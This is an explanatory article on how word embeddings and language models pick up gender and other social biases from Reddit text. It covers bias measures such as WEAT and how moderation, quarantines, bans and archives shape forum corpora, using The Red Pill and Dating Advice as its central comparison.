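# How Community Moderation Shapes the Social Biases Models Learn from Forum Text

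## How a model learns social associations from text, and how they are measured

A language model is a program that learns to predict words from a large body of text, called its corpus. In doing so, it also learns which words people tend to use about different groups, such as women and men, Christians and Muslims, or the old and the young. Some of that text comes from online forums, which are moderated by volunteers, site staff or software that enforce rules on what members may post. Moderation changes a forum's text. It is less obvious whether it also changes what a model associates with a group such as women, and the answer depends partly on how "associates" is defined.

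In *Discovering and Categorising Language Biases in Reddit*, Ferrer, van Nuenen and colleagues (2020) trained separate small models on comments from two dating forums on Reddit, a site made up of user-run communities. One forum, The Red Pill, belongs to a loose network of misogynist groups, while the other, Dating Advice, has a rule against sexist remarks. If the two models associate different words with women, the rule may be the reason, or the forums may simply attract different people who would have written differently under any rules. Assessing these explanations first requires understanding how a model learns to associate a word with women and how to measure that association.

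### From neighbouring words to lists of numbers

The models in that study are word embeddings, which give every word in the corpus a list of numbers called a vector. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. Ferrer and colleagues used 200 numbers per word and a common training method, skip-gram, which learns by predicting a word's neighbours.

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates the method with the words "the man loves his son". The program takes "loves" as the centre word and has to predict "the", "man", "his" and "son". It begins with random numbers. For each candidate neighbour it multiplies the candidate's list by the centre word's list, entry by entry, and adds up the results; a larger total means a higher predicted probability. Then it nudges the numbers so that the words which really stood there become a little more probable, and moves on to the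 next word in the corpus. In the notation of *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), the probability of a neighbour o, given a centre word c, is

p(o | c) = exp(u_o · v_c) / Σ exp(u_w · v_c)

where v is a word's vector as a centre word, u is its vector as a neighbour, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. (With up to ten million words in the vocabulary that sum takes too long, so working programs approximate it.)

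A skip-gram model can learn gender associations from text without any gender labels. Suppose that in one forum "she", "girl" and "casual" often appear near "date", "texted" and "drinks". These words need similar vectors to predict the same neighbours, so training moves them closer together. *An Analysis on the Learning Rules of the Skip-Gram Model* (2020) derives this effect from the method's equations. "Casual" ends up close to "she" even if the two words rarely appear side by side.

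An embedding's indirect measure of association is useful because plain counts of word pairs can mislead. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) reports that "male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse", because writers leave the expected case unsaid. Counting would therefore link nursing with men, whereas "nurse" lies closer to "female" in the embedding studied in the paper. Counting also has trouble with grammar. *Sexist textbooks*, a study of gender bias in schoolbooks, gives the example "he went to the doctor", which would be counted as a male doctor.

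### Cosine similarity and the bias score

The usual measure of closeness between two vectors is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. It equals the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum is 24 and each length is 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Vectors that point the same way score 1, vectors at right angles score 0, and vectors that point in opposite directions score −1.

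To find out which group a word leans towards, Ferrer and colleagues first average the vectors of a few words for each group: "she", "daughter", "her", "mother" and "female" for women, and "he", "son", "his", "him", "father" and "male" for men. Call the averages c1 and c2. The bias of a word w is then

Bias(w, c1, c2) = cos(w, c1) − cos(w, c2)

If a hypothetical word has a similarity of 0.60 to the female average and 0.42 to the male average, its bias is 0.18 towards women. Subtracting the female figure from the male one instead would give −0.18, so readers need to know the order to interpret the sign. In the Red Pill model, "casual" has a bias of 0.224 towards women, the second-highest figure for any adjective in that model.

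The score subtracts one distance from the other because closeness alone proves little. "Nurse" is near "woman" but also fairly near "man", since all three words concern people. Bolukbasi and colleagues treat the difference between the two distances as the sign of bias. Their formula differs somewhat from the one above, but the choice of formula seems to matter little. When Ferrer and colleagues used both to list the 300 most female-leaning adjectives in The Red Pill, the overlap they reported works out to roughly 277 shared words.

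The score loses information. A word with associations of 0.30 and 0.12 with the two sexes gets the same 0.18 as a word with 0.60 and 0.42, though it is much less associated with either. Each spelling has only one vector, which combines sincere uses, sarcastic uses and quotations from opponents. Some words also lean toward one sex by definition, so "brother" should be closer to "man".

Some learned associations also correspond to facts about the world. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2017) compared the gender leaning of occupation words in an embedding of Google News with women's actual share of each job, and the two were clearly related. But when the analysis also included online workers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female each job is, the ratings predicted the embedding's leanings and the employment figures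 no longer did. The embedding was therefore closer to what people believe about jobs than to who holds them, at least for these occupations and these American raters.

### The Word-Embedding Association Test

The bias score ranks single words. To measure whether a whole theme is more closely associated with one group, many researchers use the Word-Embedding Association Test (WEAT). Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan described it in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (*Science*, 2017) and modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, a psychology test that Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998. In the Implicit Association Test, people pair words as fast as they can while a computer times them. They are much quicker at labelling flowers pleasant and insects unpleasant than the reverse, and psychologists interpret the difference in speed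 as a sign of which ideas people associate with each other.

An embedding has no reaction time, so WEAT puts cosine similarity in its place. It needs four word lists. In the career test, the two target lists X and Y hold eight male names (John, Paul) and eight female names (Amy, Joan), while the two attribute lists A and B hold eight career words ("salary", "office") and eight family words ("home", "wedding"). Each name w gets a score:

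s(w, A, B) = average cosine of w with the words in A − average cosine of w with the words in B

The effect size d is the gap between the two sets of names, in units of the spread among all sixteen:

d = (average s over X − average s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

The effect size cannot exceed 2. To assess significance, the test redivides the sixteen names into two groups of eight in all 12,870 possible ways and calculates the share of divisions that produce a larger gap than the original one.

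On an embedding built from 840 billion words of web text, Caliskan and colleagues found an effect of 1.81 linking male names to career and female names to family. The psychologists' version of the test, with some 39,000 participants, had given 0.72. In the first draft of the paper, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) explain that the two figures cannot be compared directly, because the human figure reflects variation between people and the WEAT figure reflects variation between words. The difference therefore does not show that the web is more than twice as biased as people.

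For forums, the main weakness of this method is that someone has to choose the word lists in advance. Ferrer and colleagues ran the standard gender lists on The Red Pill and found the career and family pattern (p = 0.013), but no significant evidence of the usual stereotypes about science, mathematics and the arts (p = 0.411 and 0.366). These results probably understate the forum's sexism. Its members expressed other views about women in words that psychologists' lists don't contain, so the study ranked the forum's own vocabulary instead.

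A single WEAT score can also have several causes. Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, show algebraically that a large value may come from a strong tie between men and careers, a strong tie between women and family, an unusual distance between women and careers, or a mix of these. The score also does not separate open opinion from habit, an objection raised in *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019). A forum whose members argue that mothers should stay at home could get a similar score to one whose members only mention mothers at home more often.

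WEAT results can also be fragile. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) traced one result, on gender and science, to individual *New York Times* articles and found that deleting 0.07% of the articles could reverse it. Much of the effect came through rare words in the test's lists, such as "hers". This is good evidence that removing documents from a corpus can change what a model associates with women. But the researchers picked those articles for their effect on the score, and moderators remove posts for other reasons. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) reports that, according to a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues, WEAT systematically overestimates bias. The test is probably safer for comparing corpora than for measuring how biased any one of them is.

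### Filling blanks and continuing sentences

Later models such as BERT, which Google built to fill in missing words, compute a new vector for a word from each sentence it appears in instead of keeping one fixed vector per word. WEAT works poorly on BERT. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, put the WEAT words into short sentences, ran the test on BERT's vectors, and found no significant bias in any of five categories, including the harmless one about flowers and insects. They therefore measured bias with BERT's own task of predicting missing words. They gave it "___ is a programmer" and recorded the probability of "he" in the blank. Because "he" may be likelier in any such sentence, they also blanked out "programmer" and recorded the probability of "he" again. The association is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability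 to the second.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the probability of "he" rises from 0.20 to 0.30 when "programmer" appears, while that of "she" falls from 0.10 to 0.06. The natural logarithms of these two ratios are 0.41 and −0.51, and the difference, 0.92, is the bias towards men. On this measure all five categories showed significant bias. Oddly, the study also found that 80.0% of a list of positive character traits leaned towards "he", as did 78.9% of a list of negative traits. BERT apparently tied "he" more closely to personal qualities of any kind, and a reader who saw only the negative list would have mistaken this for hostility to men.

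Other researchers name a group and have the model fill in the description. Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2021), in *HateBERT*, gave "Women are ___" to the ordinary BERT, whose likeliest answers were "excluded", "encouraged" and "included". They gave the same sentence to a copy trained further on comments from banned Reddit communities, and its top three answers all insulted women's intelligence. The probe is narrow, because the ordinary model's three answers account for only about 13% of its probability and the rest are not shown. The retrained model also consistently supplied abuse when the sentence began with "you", "he" or "men". The results are therefore strong evidence that its vocabulary is coarser, but much weaker evidence that it treats women differently from men.

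Social associations in models that write text can be measured by having the models complete sentences about different groups. In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, openings such as "The woman worked as" and "The man was known for", and collected 500 continuations for each pairing of a group with a theme (occupation or respect). Sentiment analysers can score thousands of such sentences by how positive or negative the wording is, but two popular ones rated "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral. The researchers therefore also defined regard, which is whether a sentence makes the reader think better or worse of the group in it. Human ratings of sentiment and regard were almost the same on the respect prompts (a correlation of 0.95) but differed more on the occupation prompts (0.70), where the wording is neutral and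 the reader's judgement depends on the job.

GPT-2 wrote more negatively about men when the prompt concerned respect, and more negatively about women when it concerned work. A generation probe's results therefore depend on its prompts as well as on the model. Scoring errors also affect the results. The regard classifier, which was trained on 212 sentences, agreed with human labels slightly less than 80% of the time.

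### Association, stereotype, toxicity and sentiment

These measures pick up different things, and the differences matter for moderation because a rule may act on one and leave another alone.

Association bias is the degree to which a model ties a word more closely to one group than to another. "Her wedding is in June" is a harmless sentence, but a model trained on many sentences like it and few about "his wedding" will tie weddings to women. A stereotype is a general belief about what members of a group are like. It can be expressed politely, as in "Women are so good with children; she'll make a wonderful nursery teacher", which an insult filter would not stop. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that even a flattering association can do harm, for instance if a tie between women and "attractive" weakens the tie between women and "professional".

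Toxicity is rude, abusive or hateful wording. "Shut up, you idiot, nobody asked you" is toxic but doesn't mention any group, so deleting it would barely change what a model learns about women and men. Software that scores toxicity can miss abuse that contains no obviously offensive words. Only about 17% of the comments that Caselli and colleagues collected from banned communities contained a word from their list of offensive terms. Software can also wrongly flag slurs that the people they once targeted now use among themselves. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) argues that automated moderation does not capture how differently communities feel about such reclaimed language.

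A sentence can also have negative sentiment while speaking well of its subject, as in Sheng and colleagues' example, "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone". Word-by-word sentiment scores also miss the contexts in which a word usually appears. People rate the verb "cause" as neutral, but according to *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep*, it belongs to a class of words that appear overwhelmingly in either good or bad contexts.

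Attitudes toward a group and stereotypes about it often go together in real text, but an embedding can measure some of them separately. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* describes a study in which Kurdi and colleagues placed twenty social groups on a scale from good to bad, and then on separate scales for warmth and competence. The warmth and competence scores rose and fell together, contrary to the prediction of a well-known psychological theory. Stereotypes can also appear without a clear difference in attitude. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) tested an embedding that sorted occupations by gender in the familiar way, but found no clear difference in how positive or negative its male and female names were, so a check for hostile wording would have missed the gender bias.

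## What community rules and moderation do to the text a forum leaves behind

An embedding learns only from its corpus, so a forum's rules can affect what the embedding learns about women only by changing the text. Most obviously, a moderator can delete an insult before a program copies the forum. Rules also affect what people write, since members who know a rule hold some remarks back and people who dislike it may post somewhere else. Readers' votes move comments up the page or out of sight, and the company that runs the site can close a whole forum. These processes change the corpus in different ways, and some barely change it.

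### Local rules and site-wide policy

Reddit's communities, called subreddits, are subject to a site-wide content policy, an informal code of manners written by users called Reddiquette, and any rules their volunteer moderators add. For *Reddit Rules! Characterizing an Ecosystem of Governance*, Fiesler, Jiang and colleagues (2018) drew 1,000 subreddits at random from 10,000 of the more active ones in November 2016 and read their rules by hand. Only 523 had rules of their own. Of those, 127 had a rule about harassment and 105, about a tenth of the whole sample, had one against hate speech.

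A subreddit without written rules may still have moderation, because Reddit's content policy applies there too and moderators enforce many norms they have never written down. A written rule may have little effect if nobody enforces it. Gillett and Suzor (2021), in *INCELS ON REDDIT*, note that critics have faulted Reddit for failing to enforce even its site-wide rules adequately.

Those site-wide rules have also changed a great deal. Wickham and Öhman (2022), in *Hate speech, Censorship, and Freedom of Speech*, trace the changes through Reddit's announcements. In 2015, administrators wrote that users could say they disliked a group of people but could not threaten to kill them. In 2020, they said they would ban communities that "promote hate based on identity or vulnerability". A corpus covering ten years of one forum may therefore contain text written under quite different site-wide rules,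 even if the forum's own rules stayed the same.

### What moderators remove

Removed comments are hard to study because they are no longer on the site. For *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (2018), Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues recorded public Reddit comments as people posted them from May 2016 to March 2017, then requested each one again 24 hours later. Reddit returns "removed" in place of the text if a moderator has removed the comment, and "deleted" if its author has deleted it. The researchers could therefore identify the comments that moderators had removed and look up the original wording in their own copy.

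The researchers collected about 4.6 million removed comments. They discarded automatic notices and about a million replies to other removed comments, since moderators often remove everything beneath an offending remark. They then kept the 100 English-language subreddits with the most removals, which left 2.8 million comments.

To find out which norms these forums shared, the researchers trained a separate classifier for each subreddit on equal numbers of removed and surviving comments. They ran all 2.8 million comments through all 100 classifiers to predict whether each forum would have removed each comment. They then read samples of the comments that at least 96 classifiers rejected and identified eight norms that hold across most of Reddit, including norms against misogynistic slurs, racist and homophobic hate speech, personal attacks, and abuse of moderators. Other norms were more local.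 Only a cluster of three forums for videos and pictures shared a norm against hostility towards Muslims and immigrants, and some forums removed comments that only said thank you.

These norms come from the predictions of classifiers that were only moderately accurate (their average F1 score, which penalises both missed removals and false alarms, was 71.4%). The readers also could not identify the norm behind 32 of the 100 topics they examined. Still, the most widely shared norms mostly concern open abuse, so moderation on Reddit probably removes much more toxicity than stereotyping.

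Moderation can also remove replies that oppose the abuse. When a moderator deletes an insult about women together with the thread below it, the corpus loses any comment in that thread that disputed the insult. The replies that the researchers set aside made up nearly a quarter of the removals they had collected, and some were presumably objections.

Some moderators cross out offending passages and leave them legible instead of deleting them. *Perceptions of Censorship and Moderation Bias in Political Debate Forums*, by Shen, Yoder and colleagues, studies a debate group that does this on Ravelry, a site for knitters. A program that copies the text without its formatting would keep the insult but lose the only sign that the group had rejected it.

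### Restraint, selection and votes

Nobody can count the sexist jokes that members decide not to post. Chandrasekharan and Samory's team point out that their method misses what they call passive norms, which moderators never have to enforce because nobody breaks them. A forum with few removals may have lax moderators or members who know the rules well, and researchers can't tell which from the number of removals.

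Restraint may also change the wording of an opinion without changing the opinion. Someone who avoids a slur because of a rule can still write politely that women are bad at mathematics. And members can only restrain themselves if they know what the moderators object to. Of the 523 subreddits with rules in Fiesler and colleagues' sample, only 295 mentioned any consequence for breaking them. Moderators can also remove a comment without its author finding out, and an author who doesn't know about the removal has no reason to write differently next time. Reagle (2023), in *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts*, describes Reveddit, a website that helps users check whether their comments have been removed.

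Selection has a broader effect than either removal or restraint. When a person leaves a forum, or never joins, the corpus loses everything that person would have written there, including harmless remarks about films or work. Strict rules may not shrink a forum overall, however. *Shaping Online Dialogue* (2023) reports more interaction among users in subreddits that put more emphasis on restricting content. The direction of cause is uncertain, because busy forums may need more rules, and Fiesler's team found that popular subreddits were more likely to have them. Either way, a strict forum can leave as much text as a lax one, but written by different people. Selection also makes the effect of a rule hard to measure, since the text alone doesn't show whether people stayed away because of the rules or because the subject didn't interest them.

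Moderators may add to selection by treating some members more harshly than others. Shen and colleagues analysed 350,376 posts in the Ravelry group, controlling for the kinds of behaviour that usually lead to moderation. Moderators were still somewhat more likely to act against members with unpopular views, who in that group tended to be conservatives. The effect was small, and much smaller than those members believed. But their belief that moderators were biased could still drive them away, which would make the forum's text lean further towards the majority's opinions.

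Reddit users vote comments up or down, which affects how prominently the site displays them but doesn't directly remove any. A reader may never see an unpopular comment, but a program that copies the whole thread will collect it. Datasets such as *The Big Ban Theory* (2026), a collection of Reddit posts from before and after moderation actions, record each post's score next to its text, so a model developer could drop the unpopular ones. Otherwise, ordinary skip-gram training gives a comment that hundreds of people voted down the same weight as one they voted up. Scores also imperfectly reflect a community's views, because members of one subreddit sometimes organise to vote in another, a practice called brigading.

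According to Reagle, an automatic moderator on r/relationship_advice copies and then removes the text of posts that attract too many votes, partly to protect posters from exposure.

### Strict moderation in hostile forums

The_Donald, a subreddit for supporters of Donald Trump, is hard to classify as either moderated or unmoderated. It had a reputation for racist and Islamophobic posts, yet it also had more removals than any other subreddit in the 2018 study, 184,168 in ten months. Its size explains part of this, since the study counted removals without comparing them with the number of comments posted, but its moderators were clearly active. So were those of r/Incels, a forum for men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships, which also had enough removals to enter the study.

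Moderation's effect on the corpus depends on which comments the moderators remove. One of the eight widespread norms prohibited opposing political views about Trump, and which views counted as opposing depended on the subreddit. A forum can strictly enforce loyalty to its own ideology and still tolerate abuse of outsiders. If the moderators of a misogynist forum deleted every comment that defends women, the remaining text would associate women with the forum's complaints more consistently than if the moderators had done nothing, so the moderation would increase association bias.

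Reddit's paid administrators can overrule local moderators, and in February 2020 they removed several moderators of The_Donald for supporting content that broke the site's policy. They can also sanction a whole community. The mildest such sanction is the quarantine, which keeps a subreddit open but puts a warning in front of it and hides it from search and the site's general feeds.

### The quarantines of The Red Pill and The_Donald

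Reddit quarantined The Red Pill on 28 September 2018 and The_Donald on 26 June 2019. For *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit*, Chandrasekharan, Jhaver and colleagues (2020) collected every available post and comment from 180 days before to 180 days after each date. That gave them 243,758 items from The Red Pill and about 10.8 million from The_Donald. For each forum, they chose 100 comparison subreddits in which many of the same people had posted, bringing the total to more than 85 million items.

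Comparing the averages before and after a quarantine could mislead, because a forum that was already shrinking would have been smaller afterwards anyway. The researchers therefore used an interrupted time series, which estimates the trend and the sudden change together. They divided the year into ten-day periods and, for the number of posts, fitted a model of this form:

log(expected posts) = a + b × time + β × D

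where D is 0 before the quarantine and 1 after it. The term b captures the existing trend, and β captures the jump at the date of the quarantine. For The Red Pill β was −0.7418. Since e^(−0.7418) is about 0.476, the forum had about 48% of the posts that the earlier trend predicted, a fall of 52.4%. In The_Donald posting rose by 3.7%, which was not unusual next to the comparison forums.

After the quarantines, the number of new users fell by 79.5% in The Red Pill and by 58.2% in The_Donald. Chandrasekharan and colleagues counted users as new if they had not posted earlier in the data, and used the first 30 days only to identify existing members. Many comparison forums also lost newcomers, and 89 of the 100 forums compared with The Red Pill had a significant drop. The researchers suggest that the quarantine may have depressed activity in related communities, although a decline across Reddit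 could produce a similar pattern. The falls in the two quarantined forums were still significantly larger than those in the comparison groups.

The researchers counted uses of 1,300 misogynistic terms in The Red Pill and 100 racist terms in The_Donald. Neither rate changed significantly. Misogynistic terms dipped briefly in The Red Pill while members argued about the quarantine, then returned to their earlier level. Reddit's administrators had told the moderators that they would lift the quarantine only after a sustained reduction in misogyny. This gave members a clear reason to restrain themselves, but the word counts show no lasting sign that they did.

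Word lists are a rough measure of misogyny. One of the researchers read 100 Red Pill posts that contained a listed term and judged 87 misogynistic, but this check does not show how much misogyny the list misses. The rates also cover all posts in a forum rather than following individual members, so the study's conclusion that existing members did not change is an inference. It is a reasonable one because so few newcomers were arriving.

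A corpus from The Red Pill after the quarantine would therefore be about half the size that the earlier trend predicted, with about the same density of misogynistic terms. An embedding trained on that forum alone would probably learn much the same associations, since these depend more on which words appear near each other than on the total amount of text. The quarantine could affect a model trained on all of Reddit more, because The Red Pill would make up a smaller share of the training text.

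Trujillo and Cresci (2022), in *Make Reddit Great Again*, studied The_Donald over a longer period, using more than 15 million posts. After the quarantine, toxicity in the forum fell strongly at first but rose strongly in the long term, with larger effects among core users. This can be consistent with the earlier finding that racist vocabulary stayed level, because a comment can be ruder or more abusive without containing more of the 100 racist terms. After the interventions, core users also posted less in other subreddits, but their posts there were markedly more toxic.

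### Bans and where the writers go

In February 2020 Reddit restricted The_Donald so that only approved users could start new threads. Activity stopped within weeks, and most members moved to other subreddits or other sites. Nobody had posted there for several weeks when Reddit banned the forum on 29 June 2020. The ban removed years of old posts from public view, so copies of the public site made afterwards do not include them.

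How a ban affects new text depends on where the members go. Trujillo and Cresci review studies of the 2015 bans of r/fatpeoplehate, which mocked fat people, and r/CoonTown, a racist forum. Many members stopped using Reddit, and those who stayed used much less hate speech. The subreddits they moved to did not become significantly more hateful, but former CoonTown members more than doubled their posting in The_Donald. When Reddit later acted against The_Donald and incel forums, many users moved to independent websites. Fewer people posted there and they wrote less, but former members of The_Donald became more toxic. In a corpus taken only from Reddit, these departures would look like an improvement, but a corpus taken from the wider web might still include the same writers.

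After a forum is banned, some people turn instead to a forum that supports leaving the movement. Russo, Styzcen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?*, studied r/exredpill, a support forum for people who want to leave the manosphere, the network around The Red Pill. They used 48 subreddits with similar kinds of users to help estimate r/exredpill's expected activity without each sanction. After Reddit banned r/Braincels, an incel forum, activity in r/exredpill was 88.4% higher than expected and the number of newcomers was 174.3% higher. After the ban of r/MGTOW, whose members advocate giving up on women, the increases were 64.5% and 31.6%. The quarantines, including The Red Pill's, had little detectable effect.

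These percentages start from a small base. r/exredpill's data contained about 176,000 comments, compared with 9.8 million from the three misogynist forums. Joining a support forum is also only a first step towards giving up misogynist beliefs. But the study found no spike in toxicity after the bans, so it is unlikely that the newcomers were mostly there to cause trouble. A ban can therefore add text to a corpus as well as remove it, and the added text may discuss misogynist ideas in order to reject them.

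### What an archive keeps

Researchers and model developers often work from stored copies of a forum, and what a copy contains depends on when someone made it. Suppose a member posts an insult at noon and a moderator removes it at two o'clock. A copy of the thread made at one o'clock includes the insult, while a copy made at three has only the word "removed" in its place.

Pushshift, for years the main public archive of Reddit, holds the full text of some removed comments and only a placeholder for others. It collected posts soon after they appeared, often within a day according to Reagle, and websites such as Unddit used its copies to show readers text that moderators or authors had since deleted. Comments that moderators removed before Pushshift copied them appear only as a "removed" placeholder, and *Bottom-up systems at scale* (2024) counts these placeholders to examine removals across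 50,690 subreddits. A corpus built from Pushshift can therefore include some comments that a forum rejected but lack others that its moderators removed more quickly.

The missing comments are probably not a random sample. Many subreddits use AutoModerator, a program that can remove comments containing listed words as soon as they are posted, while human moderators take longer. If the archive is missing mainly the comments that were removed fastest, it lost more of the crude slurs that software catches and kept more of the abuse that a person had to read and judge.

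Most removals happen early. The 2018 study by Chandrasekharan and colleagues relied on moderators removing most offending comments within 24 hours. *Multilingual Content Moderation* (2023) found that moderators were most active in the first three days. The study compared checks of 452,000 comments a week after posting and again more than two months later, and about 93% of the removals had happened by the first check. Text copied within minutes of posting therefore still contains nearly all the comments that moderators will remove, most of which are gone a week later.

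Forums can lose a large share of their posts. Reagle checked the first 1,000 opening posts from March 2022 in each of three advice forums. Moderators had removed 43% of them in r/Advice, 48% in r/relationship_advice and 78% in r/AmItheAsshole, up from 14% in r/AmItheAsshole for March 2018. Authors had deleted between 43% and 54% themselves, including some that moderators had also removed. Many of the posts deleted by their authors may have been civil, since people often delete a post once they have their answer. Some deleted text also survives. In r/AmItheAsshole, a bot immediately copies each opening post into a comment, so a copy of the thread made after the deletion can still contain the author's words.

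It may be impossible to reconstruct what happened to older posts. *The anatomy of Reddit* (2018) notes that it is unclear how Reddit marked deleted and removed posts in its early years. Removed text also circulates separately, as with the more than two million moderator-removed comments released with *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019), which anyone can download and train on.

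*Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) finds that the official data services platforms offer researchers favour comparatively safe content, because a post disappears from them once moderators remove it, even if millions of people have already seen it. Meta's research library can take up to four days to include material from new accounts, so a post that moderators remove within that time may never enter it. Reddit data may be shifting towards safer content too. *Reddit, Pushshift, and deletion* recounts that Reddit cut off Pushshift's access in 2023, partly because Pushshift was slow to honour users' deletion requests. Archive Team, a volunteer group that preserves websites, records that Reddit has also stopped the Internet Archive's page-saving service from copying its pages since August 2025.

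Older Reddit corpora therefore probably contain more rejected text than newer ones. This affects comparisons between strict and lax forums. If the archive copied the strict forum before its moderators acted, the corpus includes sexist remarks that most of the forum's readers never saw, and a model trained on it may make the two forums look more alike than they were.

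## Two dating forums compared: The Red Pill and Dating Advice

Ferrer and colleagues, at King's College London, downloaded the comments from Pushshift, so their Dating Advice corpus may include some sexist remarks that moderators later removed. The models trained on the two forums still differed greatly. In the Red Pill model, the adjectives most closely associated with women concern sex, bodies and looks. These themes are mostly absent from the Dating Advice model, where the most noticeable pattern is that unflattering words, such as "unreliable", "pathetic" and "abusive", are associated with men. The researchers released the study in August 2020 and published it in the proceedings of the International AAAI Conference on Web and Social Media in May 2021.

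### The forums and their comments

The Red Pill takes its name from the 1999 film *The Matrix*, in which a red pill shows the hero the world as it really is. For members, "swallowing the red pill" means accepting that Western society disadvantages men rather than women, and that feminists deny this. They describe its subject as "sexual strategy in a culture increasingly lacking a positive identity for men". The forum had about 300,000 users at the time of the study.

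Dating Advice had about 908,000 members, who share tips, ask for advice and encourage one another. Its description includes the rule "Any bashing, hateful attacks, or sexist remarks will be removed". The description also discourages the jargon of pickup artists, who teach men techniques for seducing women and belong to the same misogynist network as The Red Pill. Ferrer and colleagues chose Dating Advice because it covers a similar subject to The Red Pill but seemed likely to be less biased, and they wanted to know whether their method could detect the difference. They did not set out to measure the effect of the rule.

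| | The Red Pill | Dating Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Years covered | 2012–2018 | 2011–2018 |
| Comments | 2,844,130 | 1,360,397 |
| Authors | 106,161 | 158,758 |
| Different words | 59,712 | 28,583 |
| Average words per comment | 52.58 | 60.22 |

Multiplying the number of comments by their average length gives about 150 million words for The Red Pill and 82 million for Dating Advice. The Red Pill's text also comes from fewer people, who wrote about 27 comments each on average, compared with fewer than nine in Dating Advice. Nearly all of The Red Pill's text was written before Reddit quarantined the forum in September 2018.

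### From comments to labelled clusters

The researchers removed special characters from the comments, split them into sentences and lowercased the text. They then trained one skip-gram model on each forum, representing each word as a vector of 200 numbers. They used neighbouring words up to four positions away as context and ignored words that occurred fewer than ten times.

The researchers calculated bias scores using an average vector for each sex. They illustrate the formula with short word lists, but the appendix gives eight words per sex for The Red Pill: "sister", "female", "woman", "girl", "daughter", "she", "hers" and "her" for women, and "brother", "male", "man", "boy", "son", "he", "his" and "him" for men. The appendix has no separate lists for Dating Advice, so the researchers presumably used the same words.

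They focused on adjectives, which often express a judgement, and identified them with NLTK, a language-processing toolkit. They ranked the adjectives by bias score and kept the 200 most associated with each sex in Dating Advice. For The Red Pill, they seem to have kept 300 for each sex, judging by the number of clusters they made. They chose these cut-offs based on the spread of scores.

A list of 300 adjectives is hard to interpret, so the researchers grouped similar words with k-means, a standard clustering method. It starts with a chosen number of provisional centres. It then assigns each word to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its words, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. The researchers set the number of clusters at 15% of the number of words, giving 45 clusters per sex for The Red Pill and 30 for Dating Advice. One Dating Advice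 cluster contains "irresponsible", "erratic", "unreliable" and "impulsive".

Each cluster then received a topic label from the UCREL Semantic Analysis System (USAS), a program that sorts English words into 21 broad fields with many subdivisions. The label is the most common category among the cluster's words. USAS does not recognise much forum slang, such as "dateable", so a cluster without a label took the label of the most similar cluster. These borrowed labels sometimes fit the original cluster better than the new one. In The Red Pill, for example, "interracial" formed a cluster by itself and took the label for intimate and sexual relationships from a cluster containing "lesbian" and "bisexual".

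The researchers ranked the labels for each sex by the number of clusters that had them. A cluster can have several labels if there is a tie, and the 45 male clusters in The Red Pill had 62 different labels between them. Many of these labels probably describe only one or two clusters, so the difference between 25th and 30th place means little, though a difference between first and 61st place is more informative.

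Finally, NLTK's sentiment analyser scored each word out of context, from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive), and the researchers averaged the scores for each label.

Before applying the method to Reddit, the team tried it on an embedding of Google News, using the 5,000 most gender-associated adjectives and nouns. The method recovered stereotypes that earlier researchers had found. Family labels applied to 38 clusters for women and 19 for men, while career labels applied to 24 for women and 38 for men. The evidence on science and mathematics was much more limited, with one cluster for men and none for women.

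### Women and men in The Red Pill

These were the highest-scoring words that the software identified as adjectives in The Red Pill, with the number of times each occurred:

| Associated with women | Bias | Uses | Associated with men | Bias | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bumble | 0.245 | 648 | visionary | 0.265 | 100 |
| casual | 0.224 | 6,773 | quintessential | 0.245 | 219 |
| flirtatious | 0.205 | 351 | tactician | 0.229 | 29 |
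| anal | 0.196 | 3,242 | bombastic | 0.199 | 41 |
| okcupid | 0.187 | 2,131 | leary | 0.190 | 93 |
| fuckable | 0.187 | 1,152 | gurian | 0.185 | 16 |
| unicorn | 0.186 | 8,536 | legendary | 0.183 | 400 |

Several of these are not adjectives. Bumble and OkCupid are dating services, "leary" and "gurian" are probably surnames, and "unicorn" is the forum's slang for a dream girl who doesn't exist. The researchers checked the software by hand on 100 comments and agreed with it on about 71% of adjectives. They therefore treat "casual" as the adjective most associated with women.

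A high score for "casual" makes sense in a forum about pursuing casual relationships, but it does not show whether the word describes a woman or a relationship with her. Ferrer and colleagues interpret the two lists as showing that women are judged on their appearance, while men are described by their inner qualities and strategic skill.

The male list is weaker evidence than its scores suggest. Its seven words occur a total of 898 times, compared with 22,833 for the seven female words. "Tactician" appears only 29 times in about 150 million words, which gives a model little to learn from. "Visionary" has the highest score in the table, but a regular reader of the forum might rarely see it. The female words are more frequent only among the most extreme words. DADD's *Language Bias Visualiser*, an interactive tool by the same team, shows that across all gender-associated words in The Red Pill,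 those associated with men are more frequent, while those associated with women have stronger biases.

The three most frequent cluster labels for women were anatomy and physiology, intimate and sexual relationships, and judgement of appearance. For men, these ranked 25th, 30th and 40th. The most frequent label for men was power and organising, which ranked 61st for women. Egoism and toughness ranked fifth and seventh for men and did not apply to any female cluster.

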